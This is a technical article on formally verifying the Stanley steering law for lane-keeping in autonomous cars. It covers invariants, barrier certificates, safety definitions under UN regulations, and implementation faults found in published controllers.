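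The softening constant is necessary because the formula divides by speed. Without it, when K = 0.45 per second, a 5 cm error in the measured offset turns the wheels by 13 degrees at 0.1 m/s, compared with half a degree at 2.8 m/s.

The theorem includes none of the four additions, so it does not cover the controller that drove the race. Most of the argument still holds with the softening constant, because at a fixed speed the constant only replaces K with the smaller gain K v_f / (k_soft + v_f). With k_soft = 1 m/s, the small electric car's gain would fall from 0.45 to 0.33 per second. The damping terms, which were added to deal with real delay and inertia, cannot be handled by changing the gain in this way.

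### Results in the desert

Hoffmann and colleagues report that the augmented law kept the typical root-mean-square cross-track error under 0.1 m, on terrain that included steep slopes, deep mud puddles and cliff edges. This was about as small as the accuracy of the car's position estimate allowed. In the qualifying event, Stanley was the only vehicle to clear all 50 gates in each of its runs, and it hit no obstacles. It then won the race in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds, at an average of 19.1 mph (31 km/h) and a top speed of 38 mph.

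The car's worst moments were caused by sensor problems. Early in the race, the stream of laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each time. The delayed data added nonexistent obstacles to the map, and the car swerved significantly four times. One swerve took it 10.7 m from the middle of the official route. Accurate steering does not help in such a case, because the car then follows the wrong path accurately.

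### Why verifiers use it

The Stanley law is a practical choice for verification because it steers from exactly the two numbers in the percept and has a known stability proof for the case in which both are correct. Miao and colleagues note more generally that, with a perfect state estimator, the rest of such a system is a classical control problem that can be analyzed with stability and reachability tools.

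The law is also short, taking one line for the sum and an if-statement for the two limits in Hsieh and colleagues' C code. It still tests the tools, because it contains an inverse trigonometric function and three branches. Hsieh and colleagues propose converting each branch into constraints for an optimisation solver, which would then search for percepts that break an invariant.

Their code calls atan2 instead of computing the arctangent of a quotient. This standard function takes the numerator and denominator separately, so it can handle a denominator of zero. Hsieh and colleagues warn that this makes it unclear whether a proof about the mathematical formula still holds for the program, so they check the C code itself.

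In their second case study, Hsieh and colleagues adapt the law to a farm robot that drives between rows of corn and turns by running its wheels at different speeds. The robot has no steering angle, so the modified law divides the same sum by the time step and uses the result as a turning rate. Unless the rate exceeds its limit, one step turns the robot's body to the direction in which the original law would point a car's front wheels.

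### Pure pursuit and predictive control

The usual alternative to the Stanley law is pure pursuit, which picks a point on the path at a fixed lookahead distance and steers the car along the circular arc that leads there. *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm* traces the method's first use to the Terragator, a six-wheeled outdoor robot of the early 1980s. Researchers later compared it with two other methods on the NavLab vehicles and found it the most robust and reliable. According to *An Analysis of the Vehicle Dynamics Behind Pure Pursuit and Stanley Controllers* (2023), both laws are among the most popular.

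In a bicycle model with wheelbase L, the pure pursuit steering angle is arctan(2L sin α / l), where l is the lookahead distance and α is the angle between the car's heading and the line from its rear axle to the chosen point. With a lookahead of 6.2 m and an offset of 0.5 m, pure pursuit would steer the small electric car by 2.6 degrees, compared with 4.6 degrees under the Stanley law. Pure pursuit has no separate term for the heading error, and it smooths out wiggles in the path shorter than the lookahead distance, while the Stanley law uses the nearest point of the path and responds to them.

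No steering method is clearly best in comparative tests. Snider (2009) compared a range of methods in *Automatic Steering Methods for Autonomous Automobile Path Tracking* and concluded that none works well in all applications. Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026) summarise several later comparisons in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*. In one, Dominguez and colleagues found the Stanley law slightly more accurate than its rivals on a real vehicle, but passengers felt that its quick steering movements were unsafe. In simulation, it became unstable above 25 km/h with settings chosen for low speed. In another, Rokonuzzaman and colleagues gave seven controllers equal tuning effort in simulation, and the Stanley law had the largest errors at low speed.

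Predictive control, which Lee's lane-keeping system uses, can account for steering limits and bends ahead of the car. But it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, so verification has to cover the solver as well as the car. The computation also takes time. Saeed and colleagues cite tests on a physical 1/10-scale racing car in which pure pursuit beat two predictive controllers because the predictive controllers' commands came late.

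*Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021) keeps the general form of Stanley's law but changes the details. It nests one arctangent inside another, so that the steering approaches its limit smoothly without an if-statement, and adds the steering angle that the path's curvature requires. The car can then follow a bend with no remaining error, and for bends of constant curvature the stability condition does not depend on how tight the bend is. But that condition comes from linearised equations, so it covers only small deviations from the path, which makes it less useful for a lane-keeping proof than an argument that holds for any heading.

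### When the program departs from the formula

Many programs called "Stanley controllers" implement a different steering law. *Proximally Optimal Predictive Control Algorithm for Path Tracking of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) divides the cross-track term by k_s + k_v v, where k_s is a softening constant and k_v is a separate coefficient for the speed v. It warns that the law can be aggressive at low speed if tuned for high speed, and sluggish at high speed if tuned for low speed.

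The vehicle simulator Project Chrono offers a version of the Stanley controller with a dead zone. In its documentation's example, the controller ignores any lateral error up to 5 cm and responds fully only from 10 cm. A car that is parallel to the lane and 4 cm off centre therefore stays there, and the error does not tend to zero. This hardly matters for safety in a 4 m lane, but the theorem is false for that program. The same version can add an integral term, which accumulates past errors and resets every 30 seconds. A proof would then have to include both the accumulated error and the timer in the state.

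The departure in Saeed and colleagues' benchmark was unintentional. They compared three steering laws on a 1/10-scale car and in a matching simulation, with 60 runs along a winding corridor about 10.6 m long. Their Stanley law divides by the car's speed or by 0.1 m/s, whichever is larger, to avoid dividing by zero. But the software that called the controller passed it a speed of zero in every cycle, so the law always divided by 0.1 m/s. With k = 0.80 per second, this fixed the gain at 8 per metre regardless of the car's actual speed.

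With this controller the real car averaged about 0.4 m/s, and the correct gain at that speed would have been 2 per metre. The program also slowed the car whenever it steered sharply, so the fault affected its speed. The table gives the cross-track error at which each response began for a car parallel to its path.

| Response | With the fault | With the correct speed of 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed falls to 75% | 1.0 cm | 3.8 cm |
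| Speed falls to 50% | 1.6 cm | 6.4 cm |
| Steering reaches its limit | 6.8 cm | 27 cm |

Saeed and colleagues disclose the fault and suggest that this sensitivity explains why the Stanley law took longest to finish in every comparison. On the real car, it was still more accurate than pure pursuit, with a root-mean-square error of 3.4 to 4.5 cm against 5.7 to 7.0 cm, but its steering commands were far rougher. All of these results come from a version of the law that ignores speed, so they are weak evidence about the published version.

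The fault would be easy to miss because every run reached its goal. It also doesn't contradict the theorem. At a constant 0.4 m/s, a fixed gain of 8 per metre is the ordinary Stanley law with K = 3.2 per second, and the proof allows any positive K. In the kinematic model, the error shrinks four times as fast as intended, with a time constant of 0.31 s instead of 1.25 s. But the real car's steering motor has a time constant of 0.16 s, so the assumption of instant steering is much less accurate at the faster response.

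A second difference does undermine the proof. The program measures the cross-track error about 13 cm, or half the car's wheelbase, ahead of the front axle. That point also swings sideways when the car turns, so its error again depends on the heading and can grow even when the steering is unsaturated.

Checking the controller's code alone would not have revealed the zero speed, because the function correctly applied its formula to the speed it received. Hsieh and colleagues' version uses a constant speed, so this fault can't occur there. If someone reused their code with a measured speed and the same fault occurred, atan2 would return 90 degrees for any offset to the right, however small, and −90 degrees for any offset to the left. A car roughly parallel to its lane would then swing between full left and full right lock. A proof that rules this out has to include the code that supplies the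 speed.

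## Writing the lane boundary as a safety requirement

A stability proof shows that the car returns to the lane centre, but it doesn't define where the lane ends. Hsieh and colleagues define this in the usual way, with the unsafe set

U = {(x, y, θ) : |y| > W/2}

Here W is the lane width and y is the offset of the "center of the front axle". A car at the 2.0 m limit therefore has half its width in the next lane, and two cars in neighbouring lanes could both meet the requirement while colliding on the line between them.

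### From the axle to the bodywork

A stricter requirement keeps all four corners of the car in the lane. It needs three more measurements: the body width B, the front overhang o_f (from the front axle to the front bumper) and the rear overhang o_r (from the rear axle to the rear bumper). Take a point on the car that is a metres ahead of the front axle and b metres to the left of the car's own centreline. Its sideways position in the lane is

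y + a sin θ + b cos θ

At the front corners, a = o_f. At the rear corners, a = −(L + o_r), where L is the wheelbase. The left corners have b = B/2 and the right corners b = −B/2. If the car points to the left of the lane by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, its front-left corner is the furthest left and its rear-right corner is the furthest right. The whole car is therefore in the lane when both of these conditions hold:

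y ≤ W/2 − (B/2) cos θ − o_f sin θ

y ≥ −W/2 + (B/2) cos θ + (L + o_r) sin θ

For a car that points to the right, the conditions are the mirror image.

Hsieh and colleagues give no body width or overhangs for their cart, so suppose it is 1.9 m wide, like an ordinary car, with overhangs of 0.5 m at the front and 0.4 m at the rear. When the car is centred and parallel to the lane, it has 1.05 m of free space on each side, so its front axle can move at most 1.05 m from the centre. This limit shrinks as the car turns away from parallel.

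| Angle to the lane | Largest offset, pointing toward the nearer line | Largest offset, pointing away from the nearer line |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.05 m | 1.05 m |
| 5° | 1.01 m | 0.87 m |
| 10° | 0.98 m | 0.69 m |
| 15° | 0.95 m | 0.53 m |
| 30° | 0.93 m | 0.10 m |

The last column is much stricter because the rear bumper is 2.15 m behind the point whose position y measures. When a car is returning to the lane centre, its front axle can be inside the lane while its tail is still over the line.

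The published starting set, with offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees, includes states that already violate the stricter requirement. A car that starts 1.2 m left of the centre and points 15 degrees back toward it has its rear-left corner 67 cm outside the lane. No controller can meet the requirement if the car starts outside the lane, so the starting set must be smaller. If it still allows headings up to 15 degrees, the offset can be at most 0.52 m.

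The earlier argument for the Stanley law is also no longer enough. Suppose the car is parallel to the lane with y = 1.05 m, so that its left side just touches the boundary. The controller steers 9.6 degrees to the right. One step later, the front axle is nearly 5 cm closer to the centre, but the car has turned by 1.5 degrees and its rear overhang has swung outward, putting the rear-left corner 1 cm outside the lane. A proof about the bodywork therefore needs a set of states that excludes this starting position, even though the front axle moves towards the centre.

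### Other choices in the research

Research definitions differ in much more than how they treat body width. In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) check controller code at speeds from a crawl to motorway driving. In *A Framework for Vehicle Lateral Motion Control With Guaranteed Tracking and Performance*, Gupta, Nilsson and colleagues design a controller that keeps the vehicle very close to a planned path.

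| Source | Point measured | Largest offset | Largest heading error | Speed | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | Centre of front axle | 2.0 m | No limit | 10 km/h | Straight |
| Nenchev and colleagues | Centre of rear axle | 2.0 m | 90° | 1 to 130 km/h | Bends |
| Gupta and colleagues | Centre of mass | 0.3 m | 10° | 80 km/h | Bends with a radius of at least 82 m |

The 2 m limits in the first two rows apply to opposite ends of the car. Nenchev and colleagues base theirs on typical road and car widths. If 2 m is meant as the room on each side of the car, a car 1.9 m wide needs a lane at least 5.9 m across. In a 4 m lane, their limit has the same problem as Hsieh and colleagues' limit.

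Gupta and colleagues' limit needs no such correction if the planned path follows the lane centre. Even at the maximum offset of 0.3 m and heading error of 10 degrees, a car 1.9 m wide stays inside a straight 4 m lane, provided no part of it is more than 4.4 m ahead of or behind its centre of mass. A tight limit on offset and heading can thus replace the corner formulas, but the controller must then be much more accurate than staying in the lane requires.

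Whether a controller passes can depend on the set of starting states. Nenchev and colleagues start from every state from which some sequence of steering commands could keep the car within the limits. From each of these states, the controller must choose a command that keeps the car in this set. Their checker took 4.9 minutes to find a violation by a version of the Stanley law and 7.8 minutes to pass a predictive controller.

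This doesn't contradict the stability proof. The test includes states from which the car stays in its lane only if the controller gives the right command at the right moment, and at 130 km/h the car travels 7.2 m in each 0.2 s step. A controller that fails from such a state may still be adequate from the states it meets in normal driving. The smaller starting set of Hsieh and colleagues avoids such severe states, but someone then has to show that the car is within 1.2 m and 15 degrees whenever the system switches on.

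A heading limit rules out states that an offset limit allows. For example, a car driving the wrong way along the lane centre satisfies |y| ≤ 2.0 m and has all four corners in the lane. But a very wide heading limit can include angles at which the model is inaccurate. Nenchev and colleagues allow 90 degrees, while their linearised equations use the angle itself in place of its sine, which overstates the sideways speed by 57% at 90 degrees.

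Speed and curvature depend on each other. As Nenchev and colleagues point out, no steering system can keep a car in its lane on a bend at every possible speed. They therefore make the speed controller responsible for the condition

v ≤ √(gμ/κ)

where g is gravitational acceleration, μ is the friction coefficient and κ is the curvature of the bend. For their tightest bend, with a radius of 6.7 m and μ = 0.8, the limit is 26 km/h. The steering proof may then assume that the car respects it. Gupta and colleagues make a similar agreement with the path planner, which promises to limit both the curvature of the path and how fast it changes.

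On a bend, the distance to the curved boundary must also be calculated separately for each corner of the car. The straight-lane formula is off by about a²/(2R) for a corner that is a metres ahead of or behind the front axle, where R is the bend's radius. For the rear corners of the small car on a 50 m bend, the error is 4.6 cm toward the outside of the bend.

All three studies aim to verify safety over unlimited time. The alternative is to follow the car's motion for a fixed number of steps, but Nenchev and colleagues note that the running time of such methods generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. They avoid this by first computing an invariant set and then checking the controller's code for a single step.

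### Where the law measures a crossing

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the closest legal counterpart to the research definition. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. Its first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

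The regulation requires the system to keep the vehicle inside its lane and not to cross a lane marking unintentionally. It measures a crossing from the "outer edge of the front tyre to outer edge of the lane marking". This differs from |y| ≤ W/2 because the tyre reaches the line well before the centre of the axle does, and because the painted line counts as part of the lane.

Let T be the distance between the outer edges of the two front tyres, and let M be the distance between the outer edges of the two lane markings. If we ignore the length of the tyres, the legal condition is

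|y| + (T/2) cos θ ≤ M/2

Suppose the small car measures 1.8 m between the outer edges of its tyres, and its 4.0 m lane lies between the inner edges of markings 15 cm wide. Then M = 4.3 m, and a car parallel to the lane can have its front axle up to 1.25 m from the lane's centre. This is 20 cm more than the bodywork condition allows, but 75 cm less than the research definition allows.

The front axle is a good reference point for this purpose because heading hardly affects the position of the front tyres, but the measurement does not account for the rear of the car. In the earlier example of a car 1.2 m from the centre that points 15 degrees back toward it, the front tyre is still 8 cm inside the outer edge of the marking, while the rear corner is 52 cm beyond that edge. The measurement in brackets does not cover this case, though the general duty to keep the vehicle inside its lane presumably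 does.

The regulation also permits four kinds of intentional crossing, provided that the car's sensors can judge whether entering the other lane is safe:

- a lane change
- an evasive manoeuvre in an emergency
- making way for emergency vehicles
- driving around an obstacle that partly blocks the lane

The last of these would allow a car to avoid the fallen branch that the simple research requirement forces it to hit. It applies only when a normal lane change is impossible. The car must aim to return completely to its lane, and the manoeuvre should add no more than 1.0 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the car crosses the marking by more than 1.0 m, it must check the neighbouring lane as it would for a lane change.

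Even within this one regulation, the relevant line depends on the purpose. When another car cuts in, its intrusion counts from the moment its front tyre reaches a line 0.3 m beyond the outer edge of the marking. An engineer who copied that figure into the lane-keeping requirement would give the system 30 cm of room that the regulation does not allow.

A newer UN rule, Regulation No. 178, covers emergency lane-keeping systems. The rule tracker GlobalAutoRegs dates its entry into force to 11 January 2026, and the tracker's *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS)* (2025) explains that it carries over an EU rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021). Under the EU rule, the system warns the driver and corrects the car's course only when the driver is leaving the lane unintentionally. A proof that such a system works would have to start from a car that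 is already drifting out of its lane and specify how the system recognises the driver's intention.

In January 2026, Australia proposed extending Regulation No. 178 to roads without lane markings, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On such roads, someone must choose a line before either the research definition or the tyre measurement can be applied.

A broader regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, was not yet in force in December 2026. The UN received the draft on 28 July, and the notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) therefore gives January 2027 as the expected date for it to take effect. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that its central standard requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent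 human. This standard covers far more than lane-keeping, but to turn it into an unsafe set, an engineer must first decide what a competent driver would do in each state.

### The requirement in temporal logic

An unsafe set describes single moments. Temporal logic adds the order and duration of events, which makes it possible to write down requirements such as "the car may cross the line briefly". It uses these symbols:

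| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ p | p is true now and at every later time |
| □[0,T] p | p is true at every time from now until T seconds from now |
| ◇[0,T] p | p is true at least once between now and T seconds from now |
| ¬p | p is false |
| p ∧ q | p and q are both true |
| p ∨ q | At least one of p and q is true |
| p ⇒ q | If p is true, then q is true |

Let "start" mean that the car's state is in the starting set, and let "in" mean that the car is in its lane by whichever definition the engineer has chosen. The basic requirement is

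start ⇒ □ in

A run of the car satisfies this formula if it begins outside the starting set or never leaves the lane. The car is safe if every possible run satisfies it. Hsieh and colleagues ideally want this to hold for every environment in a chosen range. A requirement limited to three seconds replaces □ with □[0,3].

To permit a brief crossing, we might try

□ (¬in ⇒ ◇[0,1] in)

Whenever the car is outside its lane, it must be back inside within one second. But this formula also accepts a car that weaves across the line forever, as long as each excursion lasts less than a second, and it accepts an excursion of any depth. A better version is

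□ (¬in ⇒ ◇[0,1] □[0,10] in) ∧ □ (e ≤ 0.2)

where e is the distance in metres by which the furthest corner is over the line, and is zero when the car is inside. Within a second of any moment outside the lane, a period of at least ten seconds inside it must now begin. No corner may ever be more than 20 cm over the line.

Suppose the small car starts parallel to the lane and 1.2 m from its centre, with perfect percepts. Its bodywork is 15 cm over the line at first, and its tail swings out to 16 cm. The whole car is inside the lane after 0.9 seconds and stays there, so the run satisfies the formula. If the car starts at the same offset but points 15 degrees toward the centre, it violates both parts of the formula, because its tail starts 67 cm over the line and takes 1.2 seconds to get inside.

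Intentional crossings, like those in Regulation No. 157, need an exception:

□ (¬c ⇒ in)

Here c is true while a permitted manoeuvre is in progress. If the driving software sets c, it can satisfy the formula by always setting c to true, and the car can then drive anywhere. The requirement therefore needs further conditions on c, such as a real obstacle in the lane and a time limit for returning to the lane.

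### When the formula is wrong

A verification tool proves the formula it receives, even if the formula doesn't express what the engineer meant. Hsieh and colleagues' case study of the farm robot contains an example. They want to avoid two dangers. If the robot is more than 0.38 m from the middle of the row, it hits the corn. If it turns more than 30 degrees away from the row, its neural network becomes highly inaccurate and the robot may be unable to recover. They write the unsafe set as

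U = {(x, y, θ) : |y| > 0.38 ∧ |θ| > π/6}

The symbol ∧ means that a state is unsafe only if both conditions hold. A robot that is a metre off course and flattening corn counts as safe if it is parallel to the row. So does one that stands in the middle of the row and faces the plants. The correct symbol is ∨:

U = {(x, y, θ) : |y| > 0.38 ∨ |θ| > π/6}

It is easy to join the unsafe conditions with "and" by mistake, because the robot is safe if |y| ≤ 0.38 and |θ| ≤ π/6. Negating an "and" statement negates each part and changes the "and" to "or", so the robot is unsafe if |y| > 0.38 or |θ| > π/6. This change is hard to notice in English, because "avoid hitting the corn and turning too far" normally means avoiding each of them.

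The slip probably did no harm in this study. Hsieh and colleagues analyse states with offsets up to 0.228 m and headings up to 30 degrees, and none of these is unsafe under either version, so a proof that the robot never leaves that region would also show that it meets the correct requirement. But a tool given only the printed unsafe set could certify a robot that drives through the crop.

Nenchev and colleagues have a misprint of another kind. Their combined list of operating conditions for steering and speed control includes

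v_min ≤ h ≤ v_max

where h is the distance to the vehicle ahead. The bounds are speeds, so the middle term should be the car's speed v, as it is when they repeat the condition for speed control alone. Taken literally, the first list puts no direct limits on the car's speed and restricts the gap to a range that makes no physical sense. A tool that tracks units would reject the line, because it compares metres with metres per second.

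Before starting a proof, an engineer can catch a wrong "and", which a unit check would miss, by evaluating the formula on a few states that are obviously safe or unsafe. For the farm robot, the single state y = 1 m, θ = 0 exposes the error. For the car, useful test states include the car parked across the lane, the car driving the wrong way along the lane's centre, and the car with its front wheels inside the line and its tail outside.

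## Finding an invariant that implies the car stays in its lane

To prove that the car never reaches the unsafe set, an engineer needs an inductive invariant that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. On a straight road with exact percepts, the invariant for the small electric car is simple enough to find and check by hand. The requirement here is the research definition, under which the centre of the front axle must stay within 2.0 m of the lane centre.

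### Why the lane itself is not an invariant

The set of all states in the lane, meaning those with |y| ≤ 2.0 m, is not an invariant because, as an earlier example showed, a car near the edge that points steeply outward leaves the lane in one step even at full lock. At y = 1.99 m and 60 degrees outward, full lock toward the center still leaves the front wheels pointing 25 degrees outward, and the next y is 1.99 + 0.28 sin 25° = 2.11 m.

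This shows only that the candidate is too large to support a proof by induction. The car may still be safe, because it may never reach such a state from the starting set. The usual remedy is to strengthen the candidate by removing states until no step leads out of the remaining set.

### A box that works

The starting set, the box |y| ≤ 1.2 m, |θ| ≤ 15°, is a good candidate. In terms of the percept, it is |d| ≤ 1.2 m, |ψ| ≤ 0.262 rad. Write A(d) for arctan(Kd / v_f), the angle at which the Stanley law sends the front wheels toward the lane centre. At d = 1.2 m, A is 0.191 rad, or 10.9 degrees. The proof has three parts.

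First, the steering never saturates, because the steering angle ψ + A(d) is at most 0.262 + 0.191 = 0.453 rad in the box and the limit is 0.61 rad.

Second, the offset shrinks. Without saturation the heading error cancels, as it does in the stability proof, and the step becomes

next d = d × (1 − KΔT / √(1 + (Kd / v_f)²))

KΔT is 0.045, so the offset shrinks by between 4.4% and 4.5% in every step. An offset of 1.2 m falls to 1.147 m after one step. Hsieh and colleagues warn that in discrete time the car can jump across the lane centre and end up further away on the other side. Near the centre, this can happen only if KΔT is more than 2, which with this gain means a time step of over 4.4 seconds.

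Third, the heading stays within its bound. The heading step is

next ψ = ψ − 0.16 sin(ψ + A(d))

The right-hand side increases with ψ and decreases with d, so its largest value in the box is at ψ = 0.262 and d = −1.2. There the car is at the left edge and points 15 degrees back toward the centre. The next heading error is 0.262 − 0.16 sin(0.262 − 0.191) = 0.250 rad, which is less than 14.4 degrees. The mirror image of this case gives the lower bound.

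A car that starts in the box therefore never leaves it, and its front axle always has at least 0.8 m to spare. The argument would work equally well for other numbers. A box with offset bound D and heading bound Ψ is inductive for this car if

A(D) ≤ Ψ and Ψ + A(D) ≤ δ_max

The first inequality is needed because the box is not inductive if the heading bound is tightened to 10 degrees. A car 1.2 m from the centre that points 10 degrees back toward it is below the law's target angle of 10.9 degrees, so the controller turns it further, to 10.15 degrees. The car is still safe, but it has left the box, so the induction fails.

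### How large the box can be

Together, the two inequalities allow the largest offset when A(D) and Ψ are each half the steering limit, or 0.305 rad. The widest box is then just under 1.96 m, with headings up to 17.5 degrees.

The second inequality is there only to rule out saturation, which keeps the proof short. If we allow saturation, the box |y| ≤ 2.0 m, |θ| ≤ 0.61 rad is also inductive. At its worst corner, the car is on the boundary and points 35 degrees outward. Full lock turns the front wheels exactly parallel to the lane, so the axle stays at 2.0 m for one step while the body turns inward. In every other saturated state of the box, the wheels point toward the centre. This is the largest inductive box in the lane, because a car at the edge of any box with a larger heading bound could move outward even at full lock.

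The invariant still excludes some safe states. For example, a car at the lane centre pointing 60 degrees outward drifts 0.35 m to the side before it turns back. To include this state, an invariant must allow steep headings near the centre but not near the edge.

The same inequalities can also be used to prove that the car's whole body is in the lane at every control step. With the assumed body dimensions, all four corners are in the lane if the offset is at most 0.52 m and the heading at most 15 degrees. These limits define a box that satisfies both inequalities, so the proof holds for any car that starts in it. A narrower range of headings allows larger offsets, up to the point where A(D) equals Ψ. A box of 0.78 m and 7.2 degrees is close to the widest possible.

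### Three error functions

Instead of choosing a set directly, an engineer can choose an error function V and use one of its level sets. If V never rises from one step to the next anywhere in a level set, the car can't leave that set. Hsieh and colleagues consider three such functions:

- V₁ = |ψ + arctan(Kd / v_f)|
- V₂ = |d|
- V₃ = √(d² + ψ²), the norm of the pair

| Function | Can it rise inside the starting box? | Do its level sets limit the offset? | Do they limit the heading? |
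|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | Yes | No | No |
| V₂ | No | Yes | No |
| V₃ | No, if ψ is in radians and d in metres | Yes | Yes |

V₁ is the size of the steering angle that the law commands. Hoffmann and colleagues use it to show that the steering leaves saturation, but it is a poor measure of safety because it can rise as the car moves toward the centre. Suppose the front axle is at y = 1.2 m and the car points 0.1905 rad back toward the centre, so that V₁ = 0. With its wheels straight, the car moves 5.3 cm closer to the centre. The heading at which the law commands zero steering is now shallower, but the car's heading hasn't changed, so V₁ rises to 0.008. The percepts were exact, so perception error did not cause the rise.

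A worse defect is that V₁ is also zero when the car is 3 m from the centre, well outside its lane, and points 25.7 degrees back toward the centre. Every level set of V₁ therefore contains states outside the lane, however small the level. Hsieh and colleagues state that both V₁ and V₂ can prove the lane requirement, but V₁ cannot prove it alone.

V₂, by contrast, never rises inside the box, but its level sets contain every heading, including the 60-degree heading in the first counterexample. It therefore needs a heading bound, and adding one gives a box again.

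V₁ and V₂ together give an inductive set, defined by |d| ≤ 1.2 m and V₁ ≤ 0.61 rad. It contains the starting box, and the steering command is never clipped inside it. At V₁ = 0.61 rad, one step of turning lowers V₁ by 0.092 rad, while the change in the preferred angle raises it by at most 0.008 rad, so V₁ decreases overall.

A function that doesn't rise in the next step may still rise later. Hsieh and colleagues define their main invariant as the set of states from which V doesn't rise in the next step, but the car can leave such a set. Near the edge of the box, V₁ can fall from 0.0100 to 0.0002 in one step and then rise to 0.0078 in the next, so the first state is in the set but the second is not. The definition gives a safety proof only if V doesn't rise from any state in a level set that contains the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones.

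### Adding metres to radians

V₃ adds the square of a distance to the square of an angle, so whether it rises depends on the units. For example, suppose a car starts parallel to the lane and 1.2 m from the centre, and one step later is 1.147 m from the centre and has turned by 0.030 rad, or 1.74 degrees. With distance in metres, V₃ falls from 1.200 to 1.147 if the angle is in radians, but rises from 1.20 to 2.08 if it is in degrees. An engineer who works in degrees would therefore conclude that the proof had failed.

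Hsieh and colleagues justify V₃ by showing that both errors tend to zero and concluding that the norm does not increase. The calculation in degrees shows that this doesn't follow. The norm does not increase in the starting box with their units, but this has to be checked separately.

They also use V₃ under a weaker condition, which lets it rise and fall as long as it stays below a fixed level. They derive the level, 1.27, by hand. It is high enough to include the starting set, whose corners have a norm of 1.228. But the level set also contains very steep headings and is not quite inductive. At y = 0.8 m, with the car pointing 56.5 degrees outward, V₃ is just under 1.270. The steering saturates, and one step later V₃ is 1.271. This does no harm in their study, which considers headings only up to 15 degrees, and lowering the level to 1.25 would fix it.

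A scaled function avoids the problem with units. Dividing each error by its own bound and taking the larger result gives

V = max(|d| / 1.2 m, |ψ| / 0.262 rad)

V has no unit, and the starting box is the set where V ≤ 1. Smaller levels of V give smaller boxes with the same proportions. Each of these boxes is also inductive, so V never rises in the starting box. Hsieh and colleagues also use scaled norms in a later experiment to divide the state space into regions.

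### Barrier certificates

The hand proof was possible because the car has two state variables and a one-line steering law. Guessing the shape of an invariant is much harder with the four variables of a dynamic bicycle model, so engineers usually use software to search for a suitable function.

Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, set out what the function has to satisfy. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state such that:

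- B is positive at every unsafe state
- B is zero or negative at every starting state
- wherever B is zero, the motion of the system does not increase it

The states where B = 0 form a barrier between the starting states and the unsafe ones. A run that begins on the safe side would have to cross this barrier to become unsafe, which the third condition is meant to prevent. This argument doesn't require solving the equations of motion or computing a reachable set. For a car that moves in discrete steps, the third condition becomes "if B ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 after the next step". For the small electric car, V₃ − 1.25 is a barrier certificate of this kind.

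The third condition, as Prajna and Jadbabaie print it, is slightly too weak. Consider a point that starts at x = −1 and moves right at 1 m/s, with every x ≥ 1 unsafe, and let B = x³. B is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe set. It increases at the rate 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only place where B = 0. All three conditions hold, but the point reaches the unsafe set after two seconds. The proof works if B must strictly decrease wherever it is zero, or if B may not increase anywhere, which is their second version of the condition.

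The second version accepts fewer certificates but makes the search easier. If two functions satisfy it, so does any weighted average of them, and efficient optimisation methods exist for problems with this property.

One of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples shows why a certificate can succeed where a time-limited reachable set fails. The starting set contains an unstable equilibrium, a state where the system could in theory stay forever but which it leaves after any small disturbance. The closer a run starts to this point, the longer it takes to leave, so no finite time limit covers every run. Their certificate, a fourth-degree polynomial, proves safety for unlimited time.

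*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the method to random disturbances by putting an upper limit on the probability that a run reaches the unsafe set. This version suits disturbances with no firm bound, because a proof that had to cover every possible disturbance would fail.

### Searching with sums of squares

To confirm a barrier certificate, software has to show that certain expressions are never negative. This is hard even for polynomials, but a polynomial can't be negative if it is a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Solving a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can produce such a decomposition and the coefficients of an unknown certificate at the same time, so the engineer needs to supply only the degree of the polynomial.

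A polynomial can be non-negative without being a sum of squares, so a failed search doesn't show that no certificate exists. For a fixed degree, the computation needed grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but a higher degree makes the problem larger. The method also needs polynomial equations, while the Stanley law contains an arctangent and a saturation limit, and the car's equations of motion contain sines. Prajna and Jadbabaie suggest replacing such terms with extra variables, or using a polynomial system whose possible motions include all those of the original.

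The stronger form of the search multiplies unknown coefficients together, which semidefinite programs can't handle. The usual workaround is to fix some of the unknowns, solve for the others, and then swap. In one of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples, a controller has to keep a variable below 5 despite a disturbance of size up to 1. The first round proves safety only for disturbances up to 0.005, the second reaches 0.625, and the third reaches 1. This kind of search can stop before it finds the best possible result.

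Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers, so a certificate may slightly violate its conditions and therefore not count as a proof. *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* refines the numerical answer and converts its coefficients to fractions that satisfy the conditions exactly.

### When the steering law is not fixed

All the sets so far are invariant under one particular steering law. But a controlled invariant set requires only that, from every state in the set, some permitted steering command keeps the car in the set. Such a set is useful when the controller has not been chosen or is too complicated to analyse. Nenchev and colleagues start from a controlled invariant set and check whether a given controller always picks a command that keeps the car in it.

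The extra freedom makes little difference for the small electric car. Whenever the car is off-centre and points outward by more than 35 degrees, no steering angle can stop it moving outward in the next step, and the Stanley law already steers at full lock. The two kinds of set differ more when a controller steers gently for comfort, because a harder correction could keep the car in its lane from states where the gentle one fails.

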